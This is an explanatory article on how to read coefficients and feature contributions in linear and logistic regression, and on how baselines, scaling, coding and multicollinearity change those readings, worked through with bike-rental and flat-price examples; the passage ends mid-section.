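# Reading feature importance from linear models, and how spurious features distort explanations when the fit is poor

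## Linear models and how well they fit

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a fixed number and adding up the results. The inputs are called features (also attributes or predictors), and the fixed numbers are called weights or coefficients. Because the prediction is a sum, people commonly read its terms as the reasons for it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual reading, in which a positive term raises the output, a negative term lowers it, and a larger term has a larger influence. Outside research, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a linear method, and gives interpretability as a reason, according to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

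### The formula and the choice of weights

For a case with $m$ features, the linear model is

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $w_j$ is its weight. The intercept $b$ is the prediction when every feature equals zero.

Logistic regression adapts the formula to yes-or-no outcomes. It computes the same sum, here called $z$, and converts it into a probability:

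$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A weighted sum $z$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The weights act on $z$, the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, rather than directly on the probability. If a feature has a weight of 0.7, one more unit of it roughly doubles the odds in every case. The change in probability depends on the starting value, so the same increase moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.67 but moves 0.95 only to 0.97.

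Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, define training as finding the model with the smallest average error over the training data. In linear regression, the error is usually the squared difference between outcome and prediction, and least squares finds the weights that minimise the sum of these errors. They add that linear regression is one of the rare cases in which a formula gives the exact solution. Most other models need a numerical search, which may not find the best model.

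A small example shows the procedure at work. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, print five hourly records from a public dataset on bike rentals, all from the morning of 1 January 2011:

| Hour | Perceived temperature (°C) | Humidity (%) | Rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 14.4 | 81 | 3 |
| 8:00 | 13.6 | 80 | 8 |
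| 9:00 | 13.6 | 80 | 14 |
| 10:00 | 14.4 | 75 | 36 |
| 11:00 | 14.4 | 75 | 56 |

With temperature and humidity as the features, least squares gives an intercept of 598.5, a weight of −1.04 per degree and a weight of −7.17 per point of humidity. The prediction for 7:00 is 598.5 − 15.0 − 580.5 = 3 rentals (the products use unrounded weights), which matches the actual count. The prediction for both 10:00 and 11:00 is 46 rentals, which is 10 too high for 10:00 and 10 too low for 11:00.

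Many practitioners discourage large weights by minimising the training error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty, where $\lambda$ is a number they choose to balance the two. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. If the hour of the day is the only feature in the bike data, plain least squares gives it a weight of 13.4 rentals per hour. Ridge with $\lambda = 10$ gives 6.7, and the lasso with $\lambda = 100$ gives 8.4. Once the lasso's $\lambda$ reaches 268, the weight is exactly zero and the feature drops out of the model. People use the lasso to get short models because it can remove features in this way. Its penalty is a convenient substitute for counting the nonzero weights, but according to *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013), the lasso is guaranteed to find the right short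 model only under conditions that real data rarely meet.

### Why people call these models interpretable

A reader can recompute the bike forecast by hand, and each weight in it belongs to one named feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand.

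Lipton found that writers who called a model transparent could mean different things. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and weights and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a unique solution, but no such guarantee exists for a deep neural network. The proof for linear models fails if, for example, a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because infinitely many pairs of weights then give identical predictions and least squares cannot determine a unique pair. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's terms to sort interpretable models, and counts linear models as decomposable because of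 their signed weights.

Nobody can hold a sum of ten thousand terms in mind, and Lipton concluded that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable. A large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even in a short model, a reader can understand a weight on "humidity" but may not understand a weight on an anonymous column or an elaborate statistical construction. Lipton argued that accurate linear models commonly have this problem, since they often need heavily engineered features to match neural networks that work on nearly raw data. He pointed to earlier work with colleagues in which linear models came close to recurrent neural networks only by giving up decomposability. Burkart and Huber report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees, holding that the argument often fails for structured data whose features already have a meaning. Tables of patients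 or loan applicants are usually of this kind, so the disagreement is partly about which data each side has in mind.

How interpretable a linear model is also depends on the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) rejects the label "intrinsically interpretable" for linear regression because a model that is easy for a practitioner to understand can be almost a black box to a layperson. Lipton also warned that the weights depend on which other features are included, even in a short model with plain features. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

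### Measuring the fit

Training error is the model's average error on the records used to fit the weights, and test error is its average error on records held out from fitting. Researchers usually get both sets of records by splitting one dataset at random, so a low test error is evidence that the model predicts well on new cases of the same kind, but not on cases from elsewhere.

Squared errors are hard to judge by themselves, because their size depends on the units. R² compares them with the errors of a model that ignores every feature and always predicts the average outcome $\bar{y}$:

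$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. R² can be negative on new data. In the bike data, always predicting the average of 23.4 rentals gives squared errors that sum to 1,963. The temperature and humidity model reduces the sum to 218, for an R² of 0.89.

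### Causes of a large training error

A model fits poorly when its error on the training data is large, whatever the cause. The outcome may be noisy, meaning that it varies in ways no model could predict from anything measurable beforehand. The features may leave out something that would help predict the outcome. The model may also be too rigid to express the pattern, even when the features contain the necessary information.

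These causes add up exactly. Write $f(x)$ for the model's prediction, $E[y|x]$ for the best possible prediction from the model's own features, and $E[y|x,u]$ for the best possible prediction if one also knew everything else relevant, $u$. Averaged over all cases, the squared error is

$$E[(y-f(x))^2] = \underbrace{E[(y-E[y|x,u])^2]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E[(E[y|x,u]-E[y|x])^2]}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{E[(E[y|x]-f(x))^2]}_{\text{rigidity}}$$

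The training error closely follows this sum when there are far more training records than weights. Underfitting refers only to the rigidity term, which is the part of a poor fit that a better model of the same features would remove.

In the bike records, temperature and humidity leave out information needed to predict rentals. Both are identical at 10:00 and 11:00, yet people rented 36 bikes in one hour and 56 in the next. Any model with only those two features must predict the same number of rentals for both hours, and the same holds for 8:00 and 9:00. The lowest sum of squared errors possible with these features is 218. Least squares already reaches it, so a neural network would do no better. A linear model with the hour as its only feature does better, with a sum of 168 and an R² of 0.91.

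Most of that model's remaining error comes from fitting a straight line to a curved trend. Its predictions are too low at 7:00 and 11:00 and too high in between, because rentals climb faster as the morning goes on. Adding the square of the hour as a second feature reduces the sum of squared errors from 168 to 16 and raises R² from 0.91 to 0.99. One record per hour is not enough to tell whether the remaining 16 comes from noise or another missing feature. A heavy penalty makes the original model fit worse. On the same data, ridge regression with $\lambda = 10$ shrinks the weight on the hour so much that R² drops from 0.91 to 0.69.

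Training error alone can therefore show that a fit is poor, but not why. Training a more flexible model on the same features and comparing the two on new records can help, since any improvement measures the underfitting. *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (2020) includes a controlled comparison of logistic regression with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. As the synthetic data became more non-linear, the logistic model's error rose while XGBoost's stayed low. When the data were close to linear, the logistic model performed better.

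An overfitted model has a small error on the training data and a clearly larger one on new data. Overfitting happens when a model is flexible enough to reproduce the random variation in its training records. Adding the third and fourth powers of the hour to the bike model gives it five adjustable numbers for five records, so the training error is zero and R² is 1. The same model predicts 23 rentals at noon and −147 at 13:00. Since no true count is below zero, the second prediction is wrong by at least 147. The failure is unusually severe because the model is forecasting beyond the last record. The version that stops at the square predicts 87 and 123 for the same hours. Making a model more flexible reduces underfitting but makes overfitting more likely, while adding a penalty does the opposite, and neither supplies a missing feature.

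### Two questions about a weight

Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania treat the terms of a linear prediction as a fully faithful explanation because they add up exactly to the output. A textbook on UNF Pressbooks says linear explanations are truthful only when a linear equation suits the relationship between features and outcome. These claims are compatible because the first concerns how the model's prediction was calculated and the second concerns how features relate to the outcome in the world. A reader of weights may want to know either.

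The bike model lowered its forecast by 7.17 rentals for every point of humidity. This number describes how the model calculates, even if its forecasts are poor, but does not establish whether humid air keeps cyclists at home. Humidity fell that morning as people started their day, and five records are too few to separate the effect of humidity from that of the time of day.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used linear models to study this distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They compared two ways of crediting features for a prediction, one true to the model and the other true to the data, in credit risk and in biological discovery. A different method did better in each, and they concluded that the choice depends on the application. This is reasonable, because a rejected borrower needs to know how the lender's formula treated them, while a biologist is interested in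 the formula mainly as a way to learn about the organism.

Readers often want to know what causes an outcome, and even an accurate answer about the data may not tell them. Lipton stressed that training finds associations, and that some unrecorded factor may influence both the feature and the outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats confusing association with causation as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high, since the assumptions needed for a causal reading are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied.

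When a linear model fits poorly, its coefficients still describe how it made its predictions, but they are weaker evidence of how the features relate to the outcome in the world. A stronger claim is that a model that fits its training data poorly tends to rely on spurious features, whose link to the outcome fails in data from another setting, and that people find explanations built on such features hard to understand.

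A model that relies on spurious features does not necessarily fit poorly, and those features are not necessarily hard to understand. In the synthetic comparison with XGBoost, the logistic model's weight on an irrelevant variable did grow as its fit worsened. But Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a model can reach high training accuracy on spurious cues alone if the cues track the outcome closely enough. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognised wolves solely by the snow in the background, a spurious feature that is easy to understand.

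## What the sign and size of a contribution say about a prediction

People usually judge a feature's influence by the sign and size of its weight, as the Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Coefficient Magnitudes (in Linear Models)* describes. The weights are the same for every case, so explaining a particular prediction also requires that case's feature values and something to compare them with.

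An invented model of flat prices shows how this works. It predicts the price in thousands from the area in square metres and the age in years:

$$\text{price} = 200 + 3 \cdot \text{area} - 2 \cdot \text{age}$$

For a 30-year-old flat of 50 m², the prediction is 200 + 150 − 60 = 290. The flats in the data average 70 m² in area and 20 years in age, so the average prediction is 200 + 210 − 40 = 370.

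### Contributions from zero and from the average

The weight of area is 3, so one more square metre adds 3 thousand to the prediction for any flat. The blog post *Explaining Linear Models* says linear models are considered interpretable because a feature's weight fully describes the effect of changing that feature, regardless of the values of the others.

The raw contribution, $w_jx_j$, is the area's term in the sum, or the weight times the flat's area. The centred contribution, $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, is the weight times the difference between the flat's area and the average area, $\bar{x}_j$.

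| | Area | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | +3 per m² | −2 per year |
| Value for this flat | 50 m² | 30 years |
| Average value | 70 m² | 20 years |
| Raw contribution | +150 | −60 |
| Centred contribution | −60 | −20 |

The raw contributions and the intercept add up to the prediction. The centred contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. This follows because the average prediction of a linear model equals its prediction for a case with average features:

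$$\hat{y} - \bar{\hat{y}} = \Big(b + \sum_j w_jx_j\Big) - \Big(b + \sum_j w_j\bar{x}_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

The intercept cancels. In the example, −60 − 20 = −80, which is 290 − 370.

Area therefore contributes +150 measured from zero and −60 measured from the average, and both figures are correct. The prediction is 150 higher than it would be for a flat with zero area, and 60 lower than it would be for a flat of average size and the same age. An owner who asks why the estimate is so low is probably comparing the flat with other flats, so its small area is a reason for the low estimate. A feature with a positive weight contributes negatively whenever its value is below the baseline.

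Raw contributions can also change sign when a feature is put on a different scale, even if the prediction stays the same. *Explaining Linear Models* demonstrates this with a made-up loan model. The only feature is income, with values between 1 and 2, and the risk of default is roughly 2 minus income. For an applicant with an income of 1.1, the raw contribution is −1.15, which suggests that income lowered the risk. Standardising income (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread) and refitting the model leaves the prediction unchanged but changes the raw contribution to +0.39. A rejected applicant could therefore be told that income lowered the risk or that it raised it, depending on a choice that has no effect on the decision. The centred contribution is +0.39 in both versions.

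The flat model has the same problem if it uses the year of construction instead of the age. For prices in 2026, the equivalent formula is

$$\text{price} = -3852 + 3 \cdot \text{area} + 2 \cdot \text{year}$$

and every prediction stays the same. The weight changes from −2 to +2, because a later year means a younger building. The raw contribution of a flat built in 1996 changes from −60 to +3,992. The centred contribution is 2 × (1996 − 2006) = −20, exactly as before.

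*Explaining a model that uses standardized features*, from the documentation of SHAP, a software package for explaining predictions, points out that transforming features one at a time before they enter the model leaves their centred contributions unchanged, but methods that mix features, such as principal component analysis, do not. For example, an analyst could replace area and age with their sum and their difference, which changes the price formula to 200 + 0.5·sum + 2.5·difference. The flat still gets a prediction of 290, and the contributions still add up to −80, but they are now −5 for the sum and −75 for the difference, two quantities that are hard to picture.

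### Centred contributions as Shapley values

A general method for explaining any model gives the same numbers. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. It considers every order in which the players could join the team, records how much the winnings change when a given player joins, and averages these changes over all the orders. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. For a model with $m$ features, the share of feature $j$ is

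$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ join before $j$.

The definition leaves open what to do about features that have not yet joined. One option is to fill them in independently, which means drawing their values from the data without regard to the values already known. The flat model then gives these averages:

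| Known features | Calculation | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 + 210 − 40 | 370 |
| Area only | 200 + 150 − 40 | 310 |
| Age only | 200 + 210 − 60 | 350 |
| Both | 200 + 150 − 60 | 290 |

If area joins first, it lowers the prediction by 60, from 370 to 310, and age then lowers it by another 20. If age joins first, it lowers the prediction by 20, from 370 to 350, and area then lowers it by 60. Each feature has the same effect in either order, so its Shapley value, the average over the orders, equals its centred contribution.

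The same argument works for any number of features. When feature $j$ joins, $w_jx_j$ replaces $w_j\bar{x}_j$ in the sum and nothing else changes, so the difference is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$ whatever order the features join in. R-bloggers (2024) checked this with three algorithms for computing Shapley values. All three gave the same values for a linear regression, and the slope of one feature's Shapley values was 0.682815, which matches its weight to all six decimal places.

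A feature that the model does not use has a weight of zero and gets no credit for the prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index received no credit at first, but it did when they filled in the absent features according to their correlations with the known ones. Giving credit to unused features in this way is the source of a long dispute over Shapley values.

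*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* argued for Shapley values over other ways of dividing up a prediction because they are the only additive division that meets three conditions. The base value and the features' shares must add up to the prediction. An absent feature must get a share of zero. If a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, its share must not shrink.

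The paper's formula for linear models uses the intercept as the base value, which gives the wrong total for the flat, 200 − 60 − 20 = 120 instead of 290. Elsewhere the paper defines the base value as the average prediction, which gives the correct 370 − 60 − 20 = 290. The intercept equals the average prediction only when the average feature values, multiplied by their weights, sum to zero, as they do if every feature has an average of zero.

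### The choice of baseline

Nothing requires the comparison to be with the average. *Explaining Linear Models* treats every explanation of this kind as the answer to a question of the form "why is this prediction higher or lower than that one?", in which the second prediction can be the average over the whole dataset or the prediction for one other house. The answer can change completely with the comparison:

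| Baseline | Baseline prediction | Area | Age | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero area, zero age | 200 | +150 | −60 | +90 |
| Average flat (70 m², 20 years) | 370 | −60 | −20 | −80 |
| Smaller, older flat (40 m², 40 years) | 240 | +30 | +20 | +50 |
| Larger, older flat (60 m², 45 years) | 290 | −30 | +30 | 0 |

All four combinations of signs appear in the table, although the model and the flat are the same in every row. In the last row, the two flats have the same predicted price, but each contribution still has a size of 30 because the smaller area exactly cancels the advantage of the younger building. A contribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline.

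Explanation methods can use different baselines without making this obvious to the reader. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) compare Shapley values with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. Shapley values explain how a person's prediction differs from the average prediction for everyone, while LIME explains how it differs from the average for similar people. If an owner compared the flat only with other small flats, its area would contribute almost nothing.

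When the baseline is the average, a centred contribution with its sign reversed is also the amount the prediction would change if that feature alone moved to its average. If the flat's area rose to the average of 70 m² while its age stayed the same, the prediction would rise by exactly 60. Chen and colleagues used this property to test explanations of a logistic regression trained on loans from the company LendingClub. They ranked the features of each hypothetical applicant by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The risk fell much further with Shapley values that fill in features independently than with the version that follows correlations. The formula implies this result for a linear model, because moving the feature with the largest centred contribution to its average changes the output most.

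But the average is not always a useful target. Applicants already close to it had little to gain from moving there, which Chen and colleagues give as one reason the benefit varied so widely between people. Someone narrowly refused a loan may learn more from comparing themselves with an applicant who was narrowly accepted.

### Ranking features by size

The size of a weight depends on the units of the feature. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The weight is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 if it is in millimetres and 1,549 if it is in miles. The predictions are identical, but a ranking by raw weight could put height first or last depending on the unit. Contributions do not depend on the unit, because the feature's value shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows.

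The usual remedy is to standardise the weights:

$$w_j^{\text{std}} = w_j \cdot \frac{s_j}{s_y}$$

Here $s_j$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the feature and the outcome. A standardised weight of 0.5 means that the prediction rises by half a standard deviation of the outcome when the feature rises by one standard deviation. Another way to rank features is by mean absolute contribution, which is the absolute value of the centred contribution averaged over the dataset. Chen and colleagues ranked genes this way when looking for those that determine the response to cancer drugs.

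Both rankings depend on how much each feature varies in the data. Suppose the price formula holds exactly in two towns, where the average area is 70 m² and the average age is 20 years. In both towns, half of the flats are 10 years old and half are 30 years old, independently of their area. In Easton, half of the flats measure 65 m² and half measure 75 m². In Weston, half measure 50 m² and half measure 90 m².

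| | Area | Age | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight, both towns | 3 | −2 | Depends on units |
| Standardised weight, Easton | 0.60 | −0.80 | Age |
| Standardised weight, Weston | 0.95 | −0.32 | Area |
| Mean absolute contribution, Easton | 15 | 20 | Age |
| Mean absolute contribution, Weston | 60 | 20 | Area |

A square metre is worth the same in both towns. Age ranks first in Easton only because the flats there are all of similar size. Its standardised weight shrinks from −0.80 in Easton to −0.32 in Weston because prices vary more in Weston. Age's unstandardised weight and spread are the same in both towns.

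Statisticians have objected to standardised weights on these grounds for decades. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, made the case in epidemiology, where researchers want to know how an exposure affects health. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, made it in political science with a small example. Three observations have feature values of 2, 4 and 4 and outcomes of 5, 5 and 6. Least squares gives a weight of 0.25, and the standardised weight is 0.50. King then adds a fourth observation exactly on the fitted line, with a feature value of 20 and an outcome of 9.5. The weight is still 0.25, but the standardised weight rises to 0.98.

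The new point also raises R², from 0.25 to 0.96, although the squared errors still sum to 0.5. King concluded that R², like standardised weights, depends on the spread of the features as well as on the scatter of the points around the line. In a dataset with extreme cases, a high R² may be a poor guide to the size of the errors.

The University of Notre Dame's *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization* extends the argument to comparisons between groups, with an example in which two populations have the same raw weights but differ in the variance of one feature. Their standardised weights make it look as though different processes were at work. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* treats this as the central weakness of standardised weights, since they mix the relationship between two variables with how much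 those variables vary in the sample.

King also objected, more basically, that dividing variables by their standard deviations does not give them a common unit. He imagined a model of yearly visits to the doctor in which each apple eaten per week reduces visits by 1.5, each orange reduces them by 0.25, and each point on a ten-point scale of trust in doctors adds 2. Apples and oranges can be compared once someone states the question. One apple prevents more visits than one orange, but if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar spent on oranges prevents five visits and a dollar spent on apples only three. Apples and trust have no common unit, and King doubted that anyone gains from learning what happens when a person eats "one additional standard deviation of apples".

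This objection applies only partly to contributions, because they are all in the units of the outcome. An area contribution of −60 and an age contribution of −20 are both amounts of money, so it makes sense to say that the first is three times as large as the second for this flat. The objection about spread still applies, as the two towns show. Current software often ranks features by mean absolute Shapley value. For a linear model, that ranking is sensitive to the sample, which is the criticism King made of standardised weights.

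Gelman accepted the main criticisms, agreeing that standardising does not establish causes, make different datasets comparable or settle which feature is more important. He defended it as a routine aid because the common alternative is to leave each feature in whatever units the data file uses. King allowed some exceptions, such as psychological scales whose units mean little and features used only as controls. In a later exchange, King (1991), in *"Truth" is stranger than prediction, more questionable than causal inference*, credited the political scientist Robert Luskin with appropriately qualifying several of his own points and showing how to extract some useful information from standardised weights.

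Gelman proposed dividing numeric features by two standard deviations. A feature that takes the values 0 and 1 equally often has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its weight already compares cases that are two standard deviations apart. If an analyst leaves that feature unchanged but divides the numeric ones by a single standard deviation, the numeric features look half as strong as they should. In Gelman's regression of American voters' party identification, the weight of the parents' party was 0.49 on the original scale, half the size of the weight for being Black, which was −0.98. After rescaling, the weight of the parents' party was 1.66 and the other weight was unchanged. The match is worse when the groups differ in size, since two standard deviations of a 90/10 split are only 0.6 rather than 1. Some programs also standardise 0/1 features, which *Beta-Select Demonstration*, a software manual,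 lists as a problem. King had advised against this because the standard deviation of a two-group feature depends on the sizes of the groups.

The ranking can even depend on which measure of spread is used to scale the weights. The University of North Carolina's *Alternative Standardizations of Regression Coefficients* gives an example in which the features OUTRATIO and POP have raw weights of 0.752 and −0.311. Scaling by standard deviations changes these to 0.584 and −0.570, so OUTRATIO ranks first. Scaling by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the data, changes them to 0.501 and −0.531, so POP ranks first. A gap this small should not support any claim about which feature matters more.

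A different correction uses only the part of a feature's spread that the other features don't account for. This better fits the meaning of a weight, which describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. The University of Houston's *Which variables have the biggest effect?* proves that ranking features by weights corrected this way is the same as ranking them by their t statistics. A t statistic is a weight divided by its standard error, so the top feature is the one whose weight differs most clearly from zero, and it may not be the one that moves predictions the most. *Odds per Adjusted Standard Deviation* (Hopper, 2015) proposes a related adjustment for comparing risk factors for disease.

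Rankings by standard deviation and by mean absolute contribution usually agree, but they differ for rare features. Suppose the price formula also added 200 for a penthouse, which is one flat in a hundred, and 20 for a balcony, which half of the flats have. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives 19.9 for the penthouse and 10 for the balcony, which ranks the penthouse first. The mean absolute contributions are 4 and 10, which ranks the balcony first. Penthouse status changes the predicted price a lot for very few flats and very little for the rest, and a single number can't describe both effects.

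### Categories, reference groups and signs

A category such as "has a balcony" needs a numerical code before it can enter the formula, and the code affects the sign. All three codings below give the same predictions, once the intercept adjusts:

| Coding | Weight | Raw contribution with balcony | Raw contribution without | Centred contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with, 0 without | +20 | +20 | 0 | +10 / −10 |
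| 0 with, 1 without | −20 | 0 | −20 | +10 / −10 |
| 1 with, −1 without | +10 | +10 | −10 | +10 / −10 |

King used the last coding and pointed out that the difference between the groups is twice the weight. A reader who assumes the first coding would think the balcony is worth half as much as it is.

With more than two groups, analysts commonly choose one as the reference and give each other group a weight that compares it with the reference. Gelman's model of rodents in New York apartments instead compares every ethnic group of residents with the average. On the scale of log odds, the weights are 0.51 for Hispanic, 0.36 for Black, −0.17 for Asian and −0.56 for white residents. If white residents were the reference group, the weight for Asian residents would be −0.17 + 0.56 = +0.39. With Hispanic residents as the reference, it would be −0.68. Both versions would make the same predictions as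 the original. A negative weight on a group therefore means only that the model's predictions are lower for it than for whatever it is compared with, other features being equal. The original −0.17 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.24.

Measuring each contribution from the average makes the total for a category's 0/1 features independent of the reference group, but the individual contributions still change with it.

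The sign of a weight can also depend on the zero point of a different feature when a model includes an interaction, which is an extra feature formed by multiplying two others. Gelman's model of party identification, in which higher values mean more Republican, includes the product of income and political ideology. On the original scales, the weight of income is −0.43 and the weight of the product is +0.15. The effect of income therefore depends on ideology, and it is −0.43 only at an ideology of 0, which is outside the scale of 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). At the midpoint of 4, one more step of income changes the prediction by −0.43 + 4 × 0.15 = +0.17. When Gelman centred and rescaled the features, the weight of income became +0.41, because it now applied to a person of average ideology. The fit and the predictions did not change.

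### Reading log odds

In logistic regression, the contributions add up to the log odds. A weight of 0.7 doubles the odds ($e^{0.7} \approx 2.01$) from any starting point, but it moves a probability of 5% much less than one of 50%:

| | Starting at 5% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before | 0.053 | 1 |
| Odds after | 0.106 | 2.01 |
| Probability after | 9.6% | 66.8% |
| Change | 4.6 points | 16.8 points |

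Doubling the odds nearly doubles a probability of 5%, which may be why people confuse the two, but it can't double a probability of 50%, since that would mean certainty. King approximates the change in probability as $w \cdot p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability. This gives 3.3 percentage points at 5% and 17.5 at 50%, both slightly off because the slope of the curve changes over the step. He argued that the uneven effect is realistic, since another thousand dollars of income hardly changes the chance of college for a millionaire's child but may matter a great deal to a family that can almost afford it.

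In Gelman's rodent model, each physical defect in an apartment adds 0.49 to the log odds of rodents, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. Three defects, or two standard deviations, add 1.47 and multiply the odds by more than four. With the other features at their averages, going from one standard deviation below the average number of defects to one above it raises the probability of rodents from about 10% to 33%.

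Contributions to a probability are also harder to divide between features. Suppose the baseline log odds are −2, a probability of 11.9%, and two features each contribute +1, bringing the total to 0, or 50%. The feature counted first raises the probability by 15 percentage points, and the other raises it by 23. In log odds, each contributes 1 in either order. A Shapley calculation on the probability scale would average the two orders and give each feature 19 points, but these shares would no longer equal a weight times a distance from the baseline. So it matters whether an explanation reports log odds or probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured the changes in their loan model in log odds.

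If the baseline is the average log odds, converting it to a probability does not generally give the average probability. Suppose one applicant has log odds of −4 and another has log odds of 0. Their probabilities of default are 1.8% and 50%, which average 26%, but their average log odds are −2, which corresponds to 12%. If an explanation starts from the average log odds but reports the baseline as 26%, the baseline and the contributions will not add up to the prediction.

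### What the reading guarantees

Once the baseline and the scale are known, the contributions of a linear model add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Anyone with the weights and the data can reproduce them.

This also holds for a model whose predictions are poor. If the 50 m² flat sells for 350, the model's prediction of 290 is 60 too low, but the contributions are still −60 for area and −20 for age. They explain why the model predicted 290, but none of them accounts for the error of 60. The contributions agree with the prediction because of how addition works, and they would agree just as exactly if the weights were random.

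## Why a weight can disagree with a feature's own link to the outcome

A weight describes how the prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, while a correlation between a feature and the outcome does not account for the other features. The two can therefore have opposite signs, even in a model that fits its data perfectly.

### Holding the other features fixed

Suppose four flats have the following prices, in thousands:

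| Area (m²) | Rooms | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 270 |
| 50 | 2 | 290 |
| 60 | 2 | 340 |
| 80 | 3 | 410 |

Least squares reproduces all four prices exactly with

$$\text{price} = 100 + 5 \cdot \text{area} - 30 \cdot \text{rooms}$$

If the number of rooms is the only feature, its weight is +70 instead of −30. Flats with more rooms cost more because they are larger. Of two flats of the same size, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms, and the model that includes size predicts a lower price for it.

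In these data, a flat with one more room is on average 20 m² larger. The larger area adds 5 × 20 = 100 to the price and the extra room takes off 30, which leaves 70. The same relation holds for any least-squares fit:

$$b_j = w_j + \sum_{k \neq j} w_k d_{kj}$$

Here $b_j$ is the weight that feature $j$ gets when it is the only feature, and $d_{kj}$ is the average change in feature $k$ for each extra unit of feature $j$. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every feature in the model, so the covariance of feature $j$ with the outcome equals its covariance with the prediction, which is $\sum_k w_k \text{Cov}(x_k, x_j)$. Dividing by the variance of feature $j$ gives the formula.

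The two weights can differ only if the feature is correlated with at least one other feature, because otherwise every $d_{kj}$ is zero. Someone guessing a price from the number of rooms alone should use +70, while someone comparing two flats of equal size should use −30.

### Unstable weights

Statisticians call strong correlation between features multicollinearity. It makes weights vary from one sample to the next, as Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, show with a standard formula. If every feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the variance of a least-squares weight is

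$$\text{Var}(w_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of records and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome that remains once the features are known. $R_j^2$ is the R² of a regression that predicts feature $j$ from all the other features. The last factor is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. It equals 1 for a feature that the others cannot predict at all, and analysts often treat a value above 10 as a sign of severe multicollinearity.

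When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the VIF is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3, so the standard error of each weight is 2.3 times what it would be without the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the VIF is 50 and the standard error is seven times as large. The true variance can be higher still, because the formula omits a second source of variation that disappears only if the outcome follows the linear model.

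Suppose these two features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome, and the outcome is also standardised. Writing $r$ for the correlation between the features and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for their correlations with the outcome, the least-squares weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{R_1 - rR_2}{1-r^2} = 0.79, \qquad w_2 = \frac{R_2 - rR_1}{1-r^2} = -0.21$$

The second feature rises with the outcome but has a negative weight. This happens whenever $R_2$ is positive but smaller than $rR_1$, which is 0.54 here. With 100 records, the standard error of each weight is 0.18, so the negative sign could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 records, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the weight is clearly negative. More data makes the estimated weight more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the correlation.

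### Small eigenvalues and opposite signs

Sharma and colleagues trace both problems to combinations of features that hardly vary in the data. In the example, the two features nearly always rise and fall together, so their difference varies little. After dividing by √2, the difference has a variance of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while the sum has a variance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. These variances are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between the features.

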